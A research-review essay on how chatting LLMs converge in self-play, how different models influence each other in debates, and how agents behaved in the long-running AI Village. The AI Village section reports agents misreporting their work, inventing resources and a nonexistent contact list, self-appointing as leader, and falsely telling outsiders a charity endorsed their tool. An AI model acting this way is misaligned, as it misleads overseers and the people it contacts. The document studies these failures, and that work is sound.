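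Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 built systems, such as a "Growth Contract" for somebody's career that two copies drafted in one conversation. Each asked the other for a job description, which neither had, until one answered "engineering" and proposed projects for this imaginary engineer. When the researchers told them to discuss climbing, the copies compared grading systems, polished a sentence about how grades vary between gyms, and ended up repeating "Grades are local" to each other.

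The researchers then tried to forbid the habit with a system prompt that banned frameworks, protocols, version numbers, decision trees and much else, and asked for natural conversation. GPT-5.2 started with a thoughtful exchange about being busy but dissatisfied. By turn 22 it had produced a branching decision procedure, and at the end it was laying down rules for writing a paragraph. In three runs with the ban in place and climbing as the topic, the copies stayed on topic but analysed falls as chains of mechanical failures. A climber who read the result thought it sounded like people who had read a lot about climbing but never done any.

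xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast went in nearly the opposite direction, towards ecstatic strings of invented physics terms that ended as word salad. Asking one copy to play a human user didn't help much. The "user" began with a question about spreadsheets, and many turns later both copies were shouting in capitals about fantasy football, beer and a video game. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. Its copies talked about self-awareness, said goodbye, exchanged empty messages, and then one of them remarked that even the silence had become a bit. In other models' conversations, a big question turned into a governance framework that the copies refined without end, or a farewell ceremony went on for a dozen turns.

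A reader of the catalogue measured the repetition by compressing the published files, since repetitive text shrinks more. The files for Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI, shrank by a factor of 57 and those for Llama 3.3 70B by 34, compared with 11 or 12 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. This method separates models that repeat themselves word for word from models that keep rephrasing, but it doesn't measure how good the conversations are.

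Several readers also tried GPT-4o, which the catalogue had left out. With ordinary open prompts, they mostly got bullet points about technology and how to consult stakeholders. One reader instead started with a "spiral persona", a mystical character that can develop in long chats with GPT-4o. A fresh copy of the model, given no description of the character, answered in the same style, and the two exchanged vows of stillness. The same model can evidently have more than one attractor state, and the opening may determine which one it reaches.

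This makes the five starting prompts a weakness. One reader found them "vaguely hippie-ish" and suggested a clinical alternative that would simply announce a test. The researchers answered that GPT-5.2 had shown its usual habits when told to talk about climbing. That is a fair reply for that model, but the wording matters more for Claude, whose supposed habit is to sound like a hippie.

### What training does to the loops

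Most developers release only the finished model. For OLMo, a family of openly released models, anyone can also download checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The researchers ran the same five prompts on several of these checkpoints.

The first stage after the base model is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The checkpoint at step 1,000 repeated lists of things it could help with and added longer and longer chains of postscripts. At step 6,000, all five conversations ended in loops, with the copies repeating the same paragraphs word for word. In the next stage, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers, the content became more varied, and in one conversation the copies moved a fantasy story forward.

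The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. Its early checkpoints gave the richest conversations, about physics, gene editing and the vampire squid. By step 2,300, however, four of the five conversations had turned into something close to spiritual bliss, with leaf emojis and lines about being, listening and waiting. Rewards for checkable answers seem unlikely to teach that directly. With only five conversations per checkpoint, some of the change may be chance, and the finished OLMo models didn't have one clear attractor state. Still, the result suggests that a meditative style can appear in a model Anthropic had no part in making, and that more training doesn't always make loops less likely.

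### The dispute over the formatting

Wyatt Walls, who had read the published transcripts, questioned whether the researchers had really given Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", because the two copies seemed to know immediately that they were both AIs. He suspected that they had received another system prompt, which was still in the code but switched off. He added that Claude models often have trouble accepting that they are talking to another Claude if they haven't been told. The weekend blog post is consistent with this, since its two Claudes sometimes argued about which of them was the real one.

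His second objection was about a conversation in which one copy suddenly claimed to have been a human facilitator all along. Walls noticed that the message began with the tag "Human" and a note that the conversation had ended. Claude models regularly report that this tag marks the user's side in their training format. The previous message had contained the word "complete", so Walls thought the model had stopped answering and was continuing a document in which a human would speak next. The copies were still talking when the 30-turn limit cut them off, so he considered the claim a slip, not an attractor state.

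The catalogue calls this plausible and says that the "secretly human" turn had appeared only once. In a follow-up, Claude was given the same conversation and asked whether it had been human. It said yes, and added that the setup had described a conversation between two AI instances. When pressed for a direct answer, human or Claude, it said Claude.

The reply didn't settle which system prompt the researchers had used. Claude's remark about the setup somewhat supports Walls, though the model could have made up the setup, as it did the facilitator. If the Opus 4.5 copies did receive a different prompt, their tendency to talk about self-awareness may come partly from being told that they were two AIs. That would affect comparisons between Claude and the other models, but not the findings about the other models themselves. Publishing the exact input for every reply, which Anima Labs' newer software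 can do, would have settled the question.

### A model that resists settling in

Kaj Sotala's *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* starts from the usual pattern, in which two models without instructions elaborate on the same thing in ever grander language. His example pairs Claude Sonnet 4 with Moonshot's Kimi K2. They begin by asking what they are, and within a few turns they are describing themselves as custodians of mystery and "wonder that wonders about wondering". In each reply, a model praises the other's last metaphor and then tries to top it.

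The phrase in the title describes Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to resist settling in like this. Such resistance should break up a loop of mutual admiration, because a model that objects to comfortable agreement gives the other something to respond to. It would also fit the disappearance of spiritual bliss in the 4.5 generation.

But objecting can also become a loop. In the catalogue, one copy of Opus 4.5 calls itself a tool that is most useful when pointed at a problem, and the other calls this a deflection. The first then replies that it worries agreeing would only be a deeper performance of self-awareness. Mythos Preview's requests for unrehearsed answers look similar. Two copies suspicious of easy sincerity can keep accusing each other of it for a long time, so a model with this habit may just have a more argumentative attractor state.

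### Why the conversations converge

Scott Alexander, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, compares self-play with asking an image model to copy a picture repeatedly. The copies are never exact, and any small bias in the errors adds up. In his example, ChatGPT turned everyone in a photo into a grotesque caricature of a Black person after hundreds of rounds, which he attributes to a slight bias towards adding diversity. He suggests that Claude has a similar slight bias towards spiritual talk, because "kind of a hippie" is the character that best fits a model presumably trained by Anthropic to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious.

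A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose every reply gets a score from 0 (no spiritual content) to 100 (only spiritual content). Each reply keeps a fraction of the previous reply's score, because models tend to match the tone of the conversation, and Claude's leaning towards spiritual content adds 3 points. The starting score doesn't affect where the score eventually settles. If a user keeps asking about flatworms, perhaps a fifth of the score carries over. The score goes from 3 to 3.6 to 3.72 and settles at 3.75, which nobody would notice. If the partner is another Claude, with no topic to return to, perhaps 97% carries over. The score then reaches 19 after 7 replies, 60 after 30 and 78 after 50, and keeps climbing towards 100.

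The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic fits several of the observations. Copies that were allowed to leave after seven turns did so before the tone had built up. A prompt that forbids a habit would reduce the leaning without removing it. With a leaning of 1 point instead of 3, the score settles at about 33, so the habit still appears, as GPT-5.2's decision procedures did. The explanation's weakness is that Alexander infers the leaning from the result he wants to explain. Someone could measure it separately by collecting thousands of single replies and checking how much more spiritual, or more like a framework, each is than the message before it. If these small shifts predicted where each model's long conversations end, the explanation would be well supported.

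*'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* offers an explanation that doesn't require models to lean towards spirituality. Each turn might make the conversation simpler, more about itself, more confident or harder to contradict, and "everything is one" scores highly on all four. This accounts well for the mystical content, but if it were a general law of conversation, GPT-5.2's conversations would turn mystical too, and GPT-5.2 writes procedures instead. Repetition probably explains why the conversations converge, and training explains most of the difference in where they end up.

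Another explanation, tentatively favoured in the catalogue, is that an endless conversation between two assistants looks like nothing in a chat model's training, so the model may slide back towards its base-model behaviour and repeat patterns. Opus 4.5's imaginary human facilitator is probably the best example, since the model seems to have written the next speaker's line the way a base model would. The loops at OLMo's step 6,000 are harder to explain this way because they consist only of offers to help and thanks for the kind words, which are typical of the assistant persona. The catalogue includes the caveat that the resemblance to a base model may be superficial.

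Researchers can also look for persona drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded these activations while openly available models played 275 characters. The characters differed mainly along one direction, which ran from assistant-like roles, such as evaluator and consultant, to figures such as ghosts. The researchers call this direction the Assistant Axis, and a model's position on it indicates how far it has moved from its default persona. Pushing a model's activations far from the assistant end often gave it a mystical, theatrical style. Some conversations caused drift without any pushing, including those that required a model to reflect on its own workings.

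Two copies of Claude Opus 4 start by asking each other about that, so their slide into mysticism is a plausible case. However, the measurements come from other models talking with users, and they may not apply to these conversations. The idea doesn't fit GPT-5.2, which seems to have become more of an assistant as the conversation went on, offering plans to a partner that hadn't asked for any. If so, it would be at the assistant end of the axis or beyond it.

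Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had used a related method in *Persona Vectors* for single traits, such as flattery. They compared a model's activations when it showed the trait with its activations when it didn't, and treated the difference as a direction that can be monitored or changed. In self-play, a researcher could track flattery and the model's position on the Assistant Axis turn by turn. Lu and colleagues also found that they could stabilise a model by keeping its activations within the normal range on the axis. If doing this in self-play stopped the bliss while the copies still talked about consciousness, drift would be a good explanation. If the bliss still occurred, the amplification account would look stronger.

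### Does an attractor state show a preference?

Two copies with complete freedom can talk about anything, so where they usually end up can look like evidence of what the model likes. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 about the bliss transcripts, it described them as positive, joyous states, if there was any experience at all, and said that such conversations should continue. One commenter on *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* thought this almost settled that the model has a preference for them.

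The post disputes this, and I think its argument is the better one. Claude would probably call many other conversations joyous if asked, and calling a state joyous afterwards doesn't show that the model was steering towards it.

Anthropic's own test of task preferences supports the same conclusion. It had Opus 4 choose between two tasks at a time and carry out the one it preferred. Writing a guide to building a cheap water filter was among the highest-rated tasks. The author argues that if two copies steered towards what a single copy chooses, they would be expected to design water filters together.

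Copies that could end the conversation did so at about turn seven, well before the state they were supposedly heading for, which is also evidence against a preference for that state. A defender of the preference explanation could answer that the copies had no way of knowing what lay ahead, or that ending politely is itself a strong habit. Both are possible, but then reaching that state is evidence of habit at least as much as of preference.

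Mythos Preview is the hardest case for the view that attractor states show what a model prefers. More than half of its conversations end with both copies writing that they are about to stop, and then sending another message. On that view, the model would prefer never to finish, even though its messages state the opposite. The copies keep going because the scaffold prompts for a reply every time and the model habitually answers.

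A better test would make the copies give up something to continue the conversation. Halfway through, a researcher could let them continue, restart on a new topic or switch to a task that the model is known to choose often, varying the order of the options. If copies of Opus 4 regularly gave up a favoured task to continue towards bliss, that would be good evidence of a preference. Such a preference would also matter for safety because, as noted in the forum post, a wish for blissful conversation is easy to satisfy, so these conversations could be offered to a model in return for cooperation.

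## Pairs of different models: which one changes the other

When two different models talk, either could draw the other towards its own habits. Members of Act I reported that this happened but gave no counts. Ko and Geiping (2026) measured it in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* by having models debate each other and comparing these debates with each model's debates against itself.

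### The debates

The 20 topics ranged from the death penalty and medical aid in dying to zoos, binge watching and Pokémon GO, and each debate lasted 20 turns. The system prompt placed both models in an online discussion forum and asked for well-reasoned opinions. It then gave one model the case for a proposal and the other the case against, introducing each case with "Intrinsically, you believe in this viewpoint". A neutral message opened the discussion. In self-play, two copies of the same model took opposite sides.

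The prompt also told each model to state its own view if the other model's message broke off, instead of completing the message. Some replies probably hit a length limit, and at least one model may have continued them the way a base model would.

The abstract gives the number of models as seven, but the number varies by analysis. The self-play results cover eight, including Claude Opus, which has no mixed-play results. Six of the other seven debated each other in every combination, while GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini. The analysis of conversational traits covers only those six.

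### How to measure who moved

Ko and Geiping used a sentence-embedding model to turn each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. These numbers act as coordinates, so similar replies are close together. Without a correction, all replies about zoos would be close together no matter which model wrote them. Ko and Geiping therefore subtracted the average for each topic, leaving only how each reply differs from others on that topic. They then compared the final replies, or endpoints.

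In an invented example with two coordinates instead of 384, model A ends self-play at (0, 0) and model B ends at (10, 0). When they debate each other, A ends at (4, 1) and B at (8, −1). In the formulas, a and b are the self-play endpoints, a′ and b′ are the mixed-play endpoints, and double bars stand for distance.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pair contraction: the share of the distance between the models that disappears | 1 − ‖a′ − b′‖ / ‖a − b‖ | 1 − 4.47/10 ≈ 0.55 |
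| Partnerward pull on A: how far A moves along the line towards B's endpoint | (a′ − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖² | 40/100 = 0.4 |
| Partnerward pull on B: the same for B | (b′ − b) · (a − b) / ‖a − b‖² | 20/100 = 0.2 |
| Dominance of A over B: how much more B moved than A | pull on B − pull on A | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |

A moved 40% of the way to B's self-play endpoint, while B moved 20% of the way to A's, so B is the dominant model. A positive dominance score would mean that the first-named model pulled its partner more than it was pulled. Both models also moved sideways by 1 unit, a tenth of the distance between their self-play endpoints. The pull doesn't include this movement, which the paper measures separately as off-axis drift.

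### Do the models have endpoints of their own?

These measures are only useful if different models end up in different places in self-play. Ko and Geiping test this with a basin separation score. They take the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, and divide it by the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own centre. All eight models scored above one, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash Lite. Ko and Geiping conclude that each model occupies a distinguishable region.

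But no model could have scored below one. The distances are measured to each of the model's endpoints, not their centre, so the numerator always includes the model's own spread. If a model and its rival both have endpoints at −1 and 1 on a line, the squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, while the model's own average squared distance from its centre is 1. Two indistinguishable models therefore score 2, and half of the eight models score less than that. A low score doesn't prove overlap either, because a rival with tightly clustered endpoints lowers it. Gemini had the tightest cluster and was the nearest rival of every other model.

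A more informative check in the paper measures whether endpoints group better by model or by topic, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by model scored 0.066 and grouping by topic scored −0.032, and shuffling the labels hardly ever produced such values. The squared distance between the average endpoints of Grok 4.1 and Gemini is also about five times what chance would produce with 20 topics, according to a rough calculation from the published variances. So the models differ, but not by much compared with the variation within each model.

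The term "attractor" fits some models better than others. By the final turn, debates on different topics had become more alike for Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but less alike for the other five models, including both Claudes.

### Claude Haiku pulls, GPT-4.1 nano follows

Pairing two different models reduced the distance between their endpoints by an average of 23.6% compared with self-play. The distance shrank by 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano but grew slightly for Grok 4.1 with Gemini. The last column of the table gives one change in the partners' behaviour relative to their own self-play.

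| Model | Basin separation | Partners | Average pull towards partner | A change in its partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 5 | 0.266 | Comments on the conversation: +0.15 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 5 | 0.357 | Flattery: +0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 6 | 0.442 | Flattery: +0.08 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 5 | 0.517 | Agreement: −0.28 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 4.08 | 5 | 0.540 | Flattery: +0.12 |
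| Nemotron | 1.50 | 5 | 0.588 | Assertiveness: +0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1 | 0.665 | Not analysed |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0 | No mixed play | Not analysed |

Claude Haiku moved least and pulled four of its five partners more than they pulled it. Its dominance was 0.54 over Nemotron, 0.51 over GPT-4o mini, 0.48 over Gemini and 0.26 over Grok. Its dominance over Qwen was only 0.04, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, so that pair is better described as a tie.

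GPT-4.1 nano ranks as the most easily moved model on the basis of a single partner. It isn't fair to compare its pull of 0.665 with averages over five or six partners. Nemotron moved 0.54 further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards it. If Haiku moved by its usual 0.27 in that pair, Nemotron moved by about 0.8, more than GPT-4.1 nano did. GPT-4.1 nano might well have moved further with Haiku too, but the two were never paired.

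The measured direction of influence within a pair can also depend on the order of the calculations. Ko and Geiping compute the scores for each topic and then average them. When they averaged the endpoints over all topics first, the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 pairings, and the mean contraction rose from 23.6% to 44%. They prefer the first method because averaging early hides how much the topics differ. Haiku's place at the top is fairly secure, since it had the most influence under four other ways of calculating influence, but the order of the models in the middle of the table is much less certain.

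The pull can be positive even if the partner had no effect. Suppose that A's self-play debate happens to end at (0, 5), and its next debate, with a partner that doesn't influence it, ends at (0, 0). B's endpoint is still (10, 0), so the line from A's first endpoint to B slopes back towards the middle, and the formula gives a pull of 0.2. The result is the same if A first ends at (0, −5). With 384 coordinates, this can happen in many more directions, and the real models' off-axis drift averaged 0.82, compared with 0.1 in the tidy example.

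The paper estimates how much of the drift is ordinary variation by swapping in self-play endpoints from other topics, which gives 0.75. The same swap could provide a baseline for the pull. Random variation would also make erratic models look easy to influence, but it can't explain the whole ranking, because Gemini's endpoints varied least across topics and it was still among the models that moved most.

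### What the partner picks up

Embeddings can show that a reply has changed, but not what changed in it. Ko and Geiping therefore had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every turn for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, which made up about a third of its argumentative moves. Its partners also made more of these comments than they did in self-play. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether they had tested their consensus or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to make similar remarks. The result fits Anthropic's self-play tests, in which Haiku 4.5 talked about the conversation itself more than about anything else.

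Nemotron's replies moved a long way towards its partners', yet it made those partners more assertive than any other model did. A model can apparently take on much of its partner's style and still pass on one of its own habits, so a single ranking of strong and weak models is misleading.

However, the trait scores don't distinguish imitation from an ordinary response. Grok was the least agreeable model in the analysis, and its partners agreed less with it than with copies of themselves. Anyone would agree less with a stubborn opponent, without having picked up a habit. Flattery prompts thanks and compliments, and a remark about the conversation is hard to answer without making another. A habit should count as behavioural spread only if it also appears when the partner's last message doesn't invite it.

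*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) comes closer to testing this, because its experiments changed the earlier messages while keeping the user's request the same. One model wrote the first four replies of a conversation, and a different model took over at the fifth. A classifier trained to recognise models by their writing then estimated which model had written the new reply. The takeover raised the classifier's score for the earlier model by 6.5 logits, multiplying the odds it gave that model by nearly 700.

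Having a third model restate the earlier replies removed 2.7 or 4.3 of those logits, depending on the model. When a third model rewrote the same content in its own style, the new reply moved towards that model, which suggests that style passes from one model to another even if the content stays the same. Copied phrases explain very little of the effect. When DeepSeek took over, only 1.3% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the history, and masking them made no difference. The effect was still there six turns later, but on an unrelated new task it was much smaller, at 1.5 logits, and weak for most of the openly available models.

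Tian also compared ten models as sources of influence. Who changes whom was partly predictable from two scores for each model, one for how strongly it influences others and one for how easily it changes. These scores explained 62% of the variation between pairings, though only 32% with a simpler classifier. Two closed models were especially hard to move. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved by 4 logits towards an openly available model and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.2, compared with 7 to 13 for the openly available models when they took over.

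In Tian's experiments, the second model receives the earlier replies as its own assistant messages, so a consistent speaker would keep the same style. In a debate, the partner's words usually arrive as user messages, but chat models adapt to those as well. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that the models matched their users' style far more than people match each other's. The people adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they would to another person. One would therefore expect any assistant to move somewhat towards its partner, so Haiku's resistance needs more explanation than the other models' movement.

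### Style can converge while opinions diverge

In Ko and Geiping's debates, each model also rated six statements about the topic from 1 to 5 after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen usually moved towards neutral whichever side they started on. GPT sometimes became more supportive of the proposal it was supposed to oppose, and Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

When the models were not assigned sides, they still settled at different levels, with Grok on the supportive side and Haiku below the midpoint. So when a model abandons its assigned side, its partner may have persuaded it, or the model may be returning to its default position.

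*To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) offers a good way to tell these apart because it tests the same model in the same role with different partners. The study ran 480 debates of 20 rounds about the cause of climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One model, the Discussant, had no assigned position. The prompt told the other, the Opponent, to argue for human causes, for natural causes or for neither. Both models rated a statement about the cause from 0 to 6 before, during and after the debate. On the scale used here, 6 is the strongest support for human causes.

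| Discussant and Opponent | Discussant's shift | Opponent's shift | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna and Luna | −0.11 | +1.23 | 1.47 | 0.21 |
| Gemini and Gemini | −0.63 | +0.07 | 1.85 | 1.60 |
| Luna and Gemini | +0.03 | −0.79 | 2.20 | 3.03 |
| Gemini and Luna | −0.93 | +1.16 | 1.63 | 2.33 |

As Opponent, Luna moved towards human causes by almost the same amount with either partner. Since Luna also started close to 6 when it had no assigned position, most of this movement is probably a return to its default rather than the partner's influence. Someone who saw only the Luna pairs might have concluded that the Discussant was very persuasive.

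Gemini's result is stranger, because its average rating moved away from Luna's in both roles and the gap between the two models widened. Gemini may have been agreeing with whatever statement it was shown. Half of the debates used the statement that human activity is the main cause, and half used the opposite. If Gemini ended up endorsing both, its ratings on the common scale would be split between 6 and 0 and average 3, well below the 4.7 it started from as Discussant. This would be consistent with how often the models accepted each other's arguments, which was in roughly nine out of ten turns. Comparing Gemini's ratings for the two statements would show whether this happened.

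However, the models often accepted an argument without changing their rating to match. Siahkamari and colleagues kept a second score that moved one point towards the partner's whenever a model accepted an argument and one point away whenever it rejected one. This score matched the model's direct rating only about a third of the time. In half of the debates, the researchers told the Opponent to manipulate the Discussant, but this had no reliable effect on the gap.

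### What short debates leave untested

Assigning opposite sides gives two models something to disagree about, which they may not have in an open chat. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the disagreement still faded, with average agreement rising from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last on a scale from −1 to 1. One debate about school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini turned into an exchange of thanks and compliments, much like self-play between some models. Without sides to defend, the models might influence each other faster, or they might have less to pass on.

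Twenty turns is also short. The conversations were still moving away from their original topics when they stopped, so an endpoint is only the last reply before the cutoff. In Anthropic's tests, some of the most distinctive patterns appeared only around turn 30. Haiku might just take longer to change than the others and eventually change too, or it might change them further. Extending a few of the most lopsided pairs to 100 turns would test this with little extra compute.

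Most of the models were small, inexpensive versions. Claude Opus, the one larger Claude in the study, varied more from topic to topic in self-play than any other model, but it was never paired with a different model. Tian's results suggest that stronger models may be harder to influence, but they come from takeovers rather than conversations between two participants.

The embeddings are probably a smaller problem, because a second embedding model, which represents each text as 768 numbers, gave broadly the same pattern of contraction. But both embedding models combine tone, formatting and subject matter in one distance, so a model that copies its partner's bold headings could look similar to one that copies its arguments. Separate measurements showed that Haiku's partners picked up its bold type and its habits of mentioning that it is an AI and wrapping up the conversation.

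In larger groups, influence can also mean getting attention. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) mixes several models in simulated communities and finds that the model behind an agent predicts how many comments its posts receive better than its assigned persona does, and that this difference grows as more models join. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports that proprietary models usually end up in more central positions than openly available ones. For example, Gemini was more central than Qwen. In the debates, however, Qwen changed Gemini considerably more than Gemini changed Qwen. The studies may have used different versions of these models, but a model at the centre of a network evidently need not be the one whose style the others adopt.

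## AI Village: agents sharing a group chat for months

The debates between pairs of models stopped after 20 turns, and the models could only write. In the AI Village, agents running on different models have shared a group chat since April 2025, and between messages they send emails, build websites and sell T-shirts. Mistakes can circulate in the chat for weeks, and several have reached people who had never heard of it. AI Digest, a charity's project to explain AI to the public, runs the Village and lets anyone watch it live.

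Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account and a place in the shared chat. The organisers post a goal, such as raising money for charity, and the agents usually work on it for one to several weeks. Between April and December 2025, the agents worked on 16 goals and 19 models took part, according to *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* by the organiser Shoshannah Tekofsky. The Village has kept growing, and by June 2026 it cost about $10,000 a month to run.

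| Period | Agents at once | Hours per weekday | People who could write in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Any viewer |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Organisers, and visitors between goals |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | Organisers |
| June 2026 | Over 15 | 4 | Organisers |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | Organisers (a side Village with 11 more agents is open to people) |

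In the early months, viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. Some of what looked like the agents' personality also came from viewers. During a contest to sell merchandise in summer 2025, Claude Opus 4 took on the role of a Dungeons & Dragons villain at a visitor's suggestion. The organisers closed the chat to the public midway through that contest. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* says the chat stayed open until August, probably because visitors could still drop in between goals. Any persona from before July 2025 may therefore have come partly from viewers.

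### The memory loop

The agents can work for months because the scaffold gives each one a memory file. Binksmith describes the loop, which has five steps:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the organisers' instructions, the current goal, the agent's memory file, recent chat messages and the agent's own latest actions.
2. The model chooses one action, such as a click or a chat message. The server carries it out and returns a new prompt, with a fresh screenshot if the agent is using its screen.
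3. After 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to consolidate, which means writing down everything it wants to keep.
4. The scaffold adds this note to the end of the memory file, clears the recent history and starts a new session.
5. When the file gets too long, the scaffold asks the agent to rewrite it, and rejects rewrites that are far too short.

Anything the agent leaves out is gone from its prompt. It can ask another model that reads the old chat transcripts, but only if it notices that something is missing. Binksmith mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again.

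This loop makes an early mistake hard to undo. In an example from the organisers, a memory file contains 37 entries about interface errors, when the agent had mostly just missed the button. After the next missed click, the file leads the agent to blame the interface again and add entry 38. Then a person explains that the interface works and the agent clicked in the wrong place, but this explanation becomes one line in a file with 38 that contradict it. Nearly everything the model reads about its computer still describes a broken machine, so what it writes next probably will too. The 38 entries also look like independent observations, although the earlier ones influenced the later ones.

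Shortening the file can make this worse. If a rewrite kept a random quarter of the lines, nine or ten of the 38 errors would remain, and the correction would be lost three times out of four. Agents don't cut at random, and a good rewrite would keep the correction and drop the errors, but the agent would have to discard 38 lines on the strength of one.

Doubts get lost in the same way. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's article for the magazine Asterisk, Kozobarich points out that a note such as "I checked the document thoroughly" stays in an agent's memory without the uncertainty that should have come with it, so the agent treats the matter as settled in its next session. OpenAI's o3 once got stuck while setting up a Twitter account and made up a name and password as placeholders. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky suspects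 that after a few rewrites, o3's notes no longer mark such details as invented.

The agents decide what goes into their files, so they also write part of their own personas. Tekofsky made this point in the Thing of Things interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, and contrasted this arrangement with the standard memory formats that AI companies provide.

### The personas the organisers describe

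o3 worked on spreadsheets for weeks at a time, whatever the goal was, and filled one with 856 rows. It claimed to have a phone, a budget and an account that really belonged to Opus 4. It also kept putting itself in charge. While the agents were organising an event, people in the chat urged them to elect a leader, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked at the votes and found 9 of 13 against o3. Since people had pushed for the election, the agents didn't produce this conflict on their own. But o3 also made itself the keeper of everyone's results in a later goal, when the chat was closed.

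AI Digest's *o3*, a page of statistics and sample messages from the agent, suggests why the others went along with this. Other agents agreed to 96% of o3's 192 requests and followed through on 71%. But o3 also agreed to all 51 requests it received. Agents in the Village apparently said yes to almost anyone in 2025, so o3 probably owed its influence to how often it made requests. Its total number of messages doesn't explain that influence, since it sent about 14 an hour while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 30.

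Gemini 2.5 Pro kept missing buttons during the merchandise contest and blamed its computer. For two weeks it wrote that it was trapped, and it published a post called "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The organisers stepped in, encouraged it at length and explained that it was mostly clicking in the wrong place. AI Village, the organisers' newsletter, counted emotional words over the Village's first 24 weeks and found that Gemini's negative language peaked around 15 July, at the end of the contest. Over the whole period, however, Gemini scored barely higher than o3 and lower than Claude Opus 4.1. These figures suggest that Gemini's despair was more of an episode than a constant pattern, although a word count can miss despair written as a dry bug report.

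The Claude agents did the most work and won most of the contests, but they also exaggerated. Opus 4 reported finishing over 50 benchmark tests after doing only a fraction, and some of its products were web pages where nothing worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported sending outreach emails and setting up an Instagram page for its shop, until a fan wrote to say that neither had happened. Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong without having matched any pieces.

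Such claims also appear in the Village's own history. Claude models write the summaries on AI Digest's timeline, which carries a warning about inaccuracies. The timeline names Opus 4.1 as the likely winner of the gaming contest, partly for finishing a mahjong game, whereas Tekofsky's review gives the win to Opus 4. According to the timeline, Gemini never listed a product in the merchandise contest, but when AI Digest announced the results, Gemini's shop had four orders and a profit of $22. o3 had eight orders and thought it had none. The summarising models seem to have accepted the agents' claims without checking them, much as the agents did with each other's, so researchers who rely on the timeline risk repeating their errors.

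Later models behaved differently. By the end of 2025, the organisers hadn't seen GPT-5.2 abandon goals for spreadsheets or invent resources. Gemini 3 Pro carried on after setbacks without expressing distress, though it emptied an inbox by archiving every message, and during a chess game it wrote as if a human were operating its computer and needed coffee. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the reliable baseline for months. Early agents had sometimes planned to attend events in person, while later ones more often assumed they were in a test or a simulation. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes a newer Gemini as a tireless worker that tends to report success too early, a fault the Claude agents had shown the year before.

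### The contact list that didn't exist

In spring 2025, the agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. o3 mentioned a list of 93 contacts they could invite. The list didn't exist, but every agent believed it did, and each wasted more than eight hours on it. The Village ran for two hours a day at the time, so this was about four days of work. The agents eventually brought 23 people together in Dolores Park in San Francisco.

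Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement, and the statistics on requests fit that explanation. The agents also had constant trouble sharing Google files, so one that couldn't open the list could blame a sharing problem, and would probably ask for access instead of questioning whether the list existed.

### How a rejection became an endorsement

In October 2025, the goal was to reduce global poverty. Opus 4.1 built a web page that checks which benefits a person may be eligible for, and the Claude agents promoted it to charities by email. Only Heifer International, a development charity, wrote back. Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received a separate, explicit rejection. Tekofsky traced what the agents wrote afterwards:

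| Agent | What it wrote about Heifer International |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, to the other agents | Heifer declined, but it "validated" the tool, which counts as social proof |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in emails | Heifer finds the tool valuable and tested its loading speed (o3 had done that), and a senior director tried it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer has fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities are joining |
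| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Heifer has adopted it and sees potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer has validated the tool and is deploying it worldwide |

This started in Sonnet 4.5's reasoning, where it took the polite refusal as proof that the charity had read and reviewed the tool. Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly, and its memory file contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof. Nothing in the loop makes an agent compare entries in its memory file, and the emails used Sonnet's claim, which was the more useful of the two.

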